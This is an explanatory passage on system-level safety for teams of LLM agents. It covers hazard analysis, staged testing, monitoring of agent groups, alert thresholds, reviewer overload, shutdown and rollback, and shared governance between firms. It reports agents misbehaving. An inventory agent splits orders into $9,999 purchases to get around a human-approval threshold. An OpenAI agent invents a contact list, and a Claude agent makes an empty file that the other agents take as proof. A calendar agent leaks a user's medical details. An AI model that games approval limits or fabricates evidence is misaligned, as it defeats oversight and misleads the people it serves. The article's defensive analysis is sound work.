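Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, propose applying system-level safety methods to language-model agents instead of relying on each agent being safe. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied this approach to a calendar agent. In their example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues.

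Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA by listing everyone the agent affects, what each person values, and how the agent could harm it. From this they derived two requirements. Notification emails must not reveal private information unless the user agrees, and every attendee must hear promptly about a change. Software outside the agent would enforce these requirements by blocking some tool calls, requiring others, and asking the user about doubtful cases.

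They then built a formal model of the tools and had a program check every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks of private data without the rules. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is strong evidence about the model, but a real system would also need correct labels for which data are private. The example has only one agent, so it doesn't test the method on a team of agents.

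*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. One hazard is that the safeguards are too weak for what the model can do. Shutting the agent down too late would then be an unsafe action, which could happen because the company's decision procedure is slow or a warning is stuck in a queue. OpenAI had a related problem when staff let the ExploitGym run continue despite an alert. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), late action may be especially hard to avoid with AI because agents can act much faster than the people supervising them.

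The coding-agent study also uses the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which looks for ways that controls weaken through ordinary use. For example, a company might grant more and more exceptions to its access rules, delete alerts that have never caught anything, and give the same reviewers more code to read. Each change seems reasonable but reduces safety. A new model can also suddenly create a gap in monitoring if the monitors are still set up for the old one.

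The analysis relies on public documents, so it can't establish whether this drift is happening at any company. It also doesn't rank the hazards, because ranking them would require incident records that only the developers have.

### From simulation to real customers

A hazard analysis produces a list of things to test. In their 2025 guide for firms that control all their own agents, Reid and colleagues name six failure modes to look for:

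| Failure mode | Example at the lamp shop |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A misread sales file leads to an oversized order and a full warehouse |
| Communication failure | "Ten boxes" becomes ten lamps |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on one model all misread the same invoice |
| Conformity bias | The approval agent accepts a forecast because the other two agents agree on it |
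| Deficient theory of mind | The buying agent prepares for high demand without allowing for a price rise that another agent is planning |
| Mixed motives | One agent tries to keep the shelves full while another tries to keep stock low |

The last two are easy to miss because each agent does its own job well. In one invented example, a retailer's agents detect a sudden rise in demand for old games consoles. The buying agent places huge orders while the pricing agent raises prices by 250 per cent, so demand collapses just as the stock arrives.

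In another example, an inventory agent has the goal of keeping plenty of stock and a finance agent has the goal of saving cash. The finance agent starts requiring human approval for any order above $10,000, so the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents can meet their own targets while the firm loses its bulk discounts.

Reid and colleagues then ask how far anyone can trust a test for such failures. They distinguish five kinds of validity:

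| Validity | What the shop should ask |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the tests cover all the important cases, including late payment confirmations? |
| Criterion | Do agents that score well in the tests make fewer mistakes with real orders? |
| Construct | Does the score measure good purchasing, or only how often the agents agree? |
| External | Will agents that behave well with simulated suppliers do so with real ones? |
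| Consequential | What harm would follow if the owner relied on the score and it was wrong? |

No single test can answer all these questions, so Reid and colleagues recommend four stages. Agents start in simplified simulations, then move to a sandbox, which is realistic but isolated from the outside world. The third stage is a pilot, a small real deployment with extra supervision, and the fourth is full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage don't agree with those of the stage before, the firm should find out why before it continues.

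What counts as an acceptable risk depends on the business, so the shop has to choose its own pass marks. It might use these:

| Before moving to | The shop requires |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | A simulation of every scenario from the hazard analysis, with no serious fault left unrepaired |
| Pilot | 300 sandbox runs, a number fixed in advance, without a wrong order, and a successful test of the stop button |
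| Full deployment | A pilot failure rate in line with the sandbox results, and a trial period with normal supervision |

In the sandbox, 300 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent. If the rate in the pilot were also 1 per cent, 200 real orders would contain about two failures on average, and the chance of six or more would be less than 2 per cent. Six failures in the pilot would therefore be a good reason to go back to the sandbox.

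A pilot can also make a system look safer than it is. Reid and colleagues warn that close human supervision may hide coordination problems that appear when people supervise less closely. Suppose the agents get 5 per cent of orders wrong, and an employee who checks every order catches 90 per cent of the mistakes. Then 0.5 per cent of orders go out wrong. If the employee later checks only one order in ten, that rises to about 4.6 per cent, even though the agents make mistakes at the same rate as before.

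Counting the employee's corrections would reveal these hidden mistakes, but it could still miss a failure that builds up over time. With the runaway orders, the employee might reduce each order from 110 lamps to 100. The next forecast would then start from 100 again, so the pilot's records would contain only a series of small corrections. The shop could safely find out how far the orders would grow without these corrections by running a copy of the system in the sandbox on the same data.

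### Monitoring the group

Reid and colleagues suggest collecting the agents' messages, actions and stored memory, along with measures such as the number of tool calls per step. A monitor that checks each agent separately will miss the same failures as a test of each agent, so the shop also needs measures for the whole group. Each can change for harmless reasons too:

| Signal | What the shop could measure | Possible harmless cause |
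|---|---|---|
| Message volume | Messages between agents per order | An unusually complicated order |
| Repeated actions | Identical requests to a supplier or the payment system | A short outage |
| Resource use | Computing costs and tool calls per completed order | A new product range |
| Falling diversity | How evenly orders are spread over suppliers | One supplier really is the best |
| Delayed harm | Unsold stock, returns and disputes | A change in fashion |

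Message volume would have been a useful signal when OpenAI's agents filled their message board, and repeated actions would have been one when Anthropic's agents flooded the job queue.

To measure diversity, the shop can calculate the chance that two decisions picked at random name different suppliers,

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where *pᵢ* is supplier *i*'s share of the decisions. If ten buying agents are spread evenly over five suppliers, D is 0.8. If nine of them choose Acme and one chooses Brightway, D falls to 0.18. Each agent may have a good reason to choose Acme, but the shop now depends heavily on one supplier.

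Delayed harm is the hardest to catch. If the shop places 100 orders a month and takes three months to find out that lamps aren't selling, it will have placed about 300 more orders by then. The shop should keep a record that links each delivery to the run that ordered it. Otherwise, it may notice the unsold stock but be unable to tell which decisions caused it.

### Thresholds and human reviewers

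A monitor raises an alarm when its measurement crosses a threshold. If the shop sets the threshold low, harmless changes will trigger alarms. With five independent monitors that each raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, the shop will have at least one false alarm on about 5 per cent of days, or 18 days a year. If it sets the threshold high, it will find out about real problems later.

A threshold that moves with recent behaviour can also miss slow changes. The approval agent's 15 per cent rule has this weakness, and so does an alarm that compares this week's messages with last week's. The shop should also compare each measure with a fixed starting point and review that starting point whenever it changes a model.

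An alarm is useful only if someone has time to deal with it. An employee who needs two minutes to check an order and has six hours a day can check 180 orders, but ten agents that each place 40 orders a day would produce 400. Overloaded reviewers tend to approve everything, and this can go unnoticed for a long time before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and pausing less important agents when there is too much to review. They also suggest letting software handle small, reversible actions so that people can concentrate on serious ones.

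Measured detection rates, such as those for Wu and Gong's cross-department check and Lee and colleagues' companion programs, come mostly from test environments, where researchers know which faults they planted. In real use, nobody knows how many failures a monitor has missed.

A firm can estimate its detection rate by slipping known bad outputs into the decisions that humans approve and counting how many they catch, as Reid and colleagues propose. If the lamp shop planted 20 wrong orders and its employee caught 17, the detection rate would be 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 62 to 97 per cent. The shop would have to block the planted orders from reaching a supplier, and the estimate would cover only the kinds of error it thought to plant.

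### Stopping, undoing and reporting

When something goes wrong, the shop needs to stop every agent involved. If it stops an orchestrator, the agents that the orchestrator started may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a stop command reach all of them, and that each agent also have a time limit in case the command fails.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. It can restore files and agents' memories, but it can't take back a payment or make a supplier forget a confidential email. A waiting period before an order becomes final gives people a chance to cancel it, but only if someone knows the order is pending. The delay before Google's quota cut didn't prevent the failure because no one knew the cut was pending.

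Rolling back one agent may not be enough, because its mistake may have spread. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for it, even though humans repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Resetting o3 would not have removed the file or the other agents' memories of it.

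The false belief spread among the AI Village agents even though they used different models from several companies. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. Such a record could have exposed the empty file sooner.

Incident reports help other firms learn from a failure. But public databases mainly contain dramatic incidents, because companies have little reason to publicise mistakes they caught themselves. The databases also can't provide a failure rate, since nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. In some group failures, every agent made a reasonable decision and the combination did the damage. A form that requires the reporter to name one agent at fault will then produce a misleading answer.

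### Agents that belong to someone else

So far the lamp shop has owned and controlled all its agents. In 2026 Reid and colleagues warned that firms can lose this control without noticing. If a supplier starts using an agent to answer the shop's emails, that agent becomes part of the system, and the shop can't inspect it or switch it off.

Mistakes also become harder to undo when an agent deals with another company. In another invented example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A manager could cancel a purchase made inside one company, but here the seller also has a claim, so the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the agent's authority again just before it commits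 would prevent this mistake.

Some safeguards require firms to agree on common rules, an arrangement called federated governance. The firms can test their agents in a shared sandbox, give every agent an identity linked to a responsible person or firm, and sign their own entries in a common log. A firm can't later deny having recorded an entry it signed, though the signature doesn't prove that the recorded action happened. A marketplace can also add short delays to transactions and pause trading if too many agents take the same action at once.

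Without a shared sandbox, the lamp shop can test against imitations of its suppliers' agents. Reid and colleagues consider this less reliable than joint testing, because the result depends on the shop's guesses about how the real agents work. Even a good joint test can go out of date when a member changes its model or a new firm joins.

In an open environment, nobody can test or stop the whole system. Reputation scores offer limited protection, because one operator can create many agents that recommend one another. Security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

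The safest approach for the lamp shop is to treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker and limit what its own agents can do. For example, it could let its buying agent collect quotes from unknown sellers but order only from approved suppliers. This protects the shop's money, but not the wider market. If thousands of agents all switch to the cheapest seller and then leave when its prices rise, no single shop can stop the resulting swings.

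### What developers publish and officials advise

Anderson found few group tests in developers' system cards, so the cards offer little help with any of this. A firm that builds a team of agents therefore has to do most of the group testing itself, even if the developer has tested the model thoroughly.

Developers' published safety plans also leave some responsibilities unclear. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found plans that specify who may expand a model's internal use but not who may reduce it. They don't name who is responsible for some other tasks, including assessing catastrophic risks and producing quarterly summaries, both of which the law already requires. The companies may have assigned these tasks without saying so publicly.

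California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act require developers to publish safety frameworks. According to the same study, the law does not generally require data on whether the controls still work, such as how long staff take to respond to an alert or how much code each reviewer handles. The study recommends publishing summaries and giving auditors the full figures in confidence, since the details could help an attacker.

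Reid and colleagues refer organisations seeking advice on single agents to *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator IMDA, and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from Australia's signals intelligence agency and its Five Eyes partners. They also recommend a 2026 list of the top ten risks in agent applications from OWASP, a security organisation. Their report adds the failures that arise between agents and offers a selection of possible controls without prescribing any.

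Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of AI researchers' shared priorities, describes uneven progress on the infrastructure that connected agents need. Agreement is strongest on giving agents verifiable identities, though some popular agents still ignore websites' rules for automated visitors. Tools for detecting and correcting harmful behaviour are less mature, and most work only inside a single system, so they would miss many failures that cross from one firm to another.

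### Is it worth the cost?

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, report that people who build products with machine learning seldom look for hazards in advance. Spending weeks of engineering time on hazard analysis is reasonable for Google but not for a lamp shop. A small firm can do a shorter version, concentrating on actions it can't undo, such as payments. It can also use fewer agents. Reid and colleagues advise firms to consider whether a fixed sequence of steps would be enough, which would leave fewer interactions to analyse. A lack of engineering time isn't always a good reason for inaction, though. *Singapore Consensus 2026* notes that researchers had long known how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents.

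When several agents contribute to a failure, it may be unclear who is responsible. A firm can partly resolve this beforehand by making one person responsible for each agent and another responsible for the whole system. Like the safety lead in the sepsis experiment, the person responsible for the whole system needs the authority to change or stop other people's agents. When the agents belong to different firms, the firms need to agree by contract who pays for a failure. In an open environment, there may be no contract and no way to identify the other party.

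Staged release also exposes real customers to a system that is still being tested. The usual defence is that any release does this, and a pilot exposes fewer people. That is a good argument for the lamp shop, which can refund a customer who receives the wrong lamp, but a much weaker one for a hospital, where even a small pilot could kill someone. A pilot is easier to justify if the people affected know about it, can choose a human instead, and would suffer only harm that the firm can put right.

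There is little direct evidence that staged release reduces the number of incidents. Reid and colleagues argue for it but don't compare firms that use stages with firms that don't. Some of the benefit comes from exposing fewer orders to a fault at first. If 5 per cent of orders go wrong, a pilot of 200 orders produces about ten wrong ones, while a full release of 10,000 produces about 500. But the pilot prevents the other 490 only if the shop notices the problem and fixes it before expanding. A fault that affects one order in 10,000 has only about a 2 per cent chance of appearing in the pilot.
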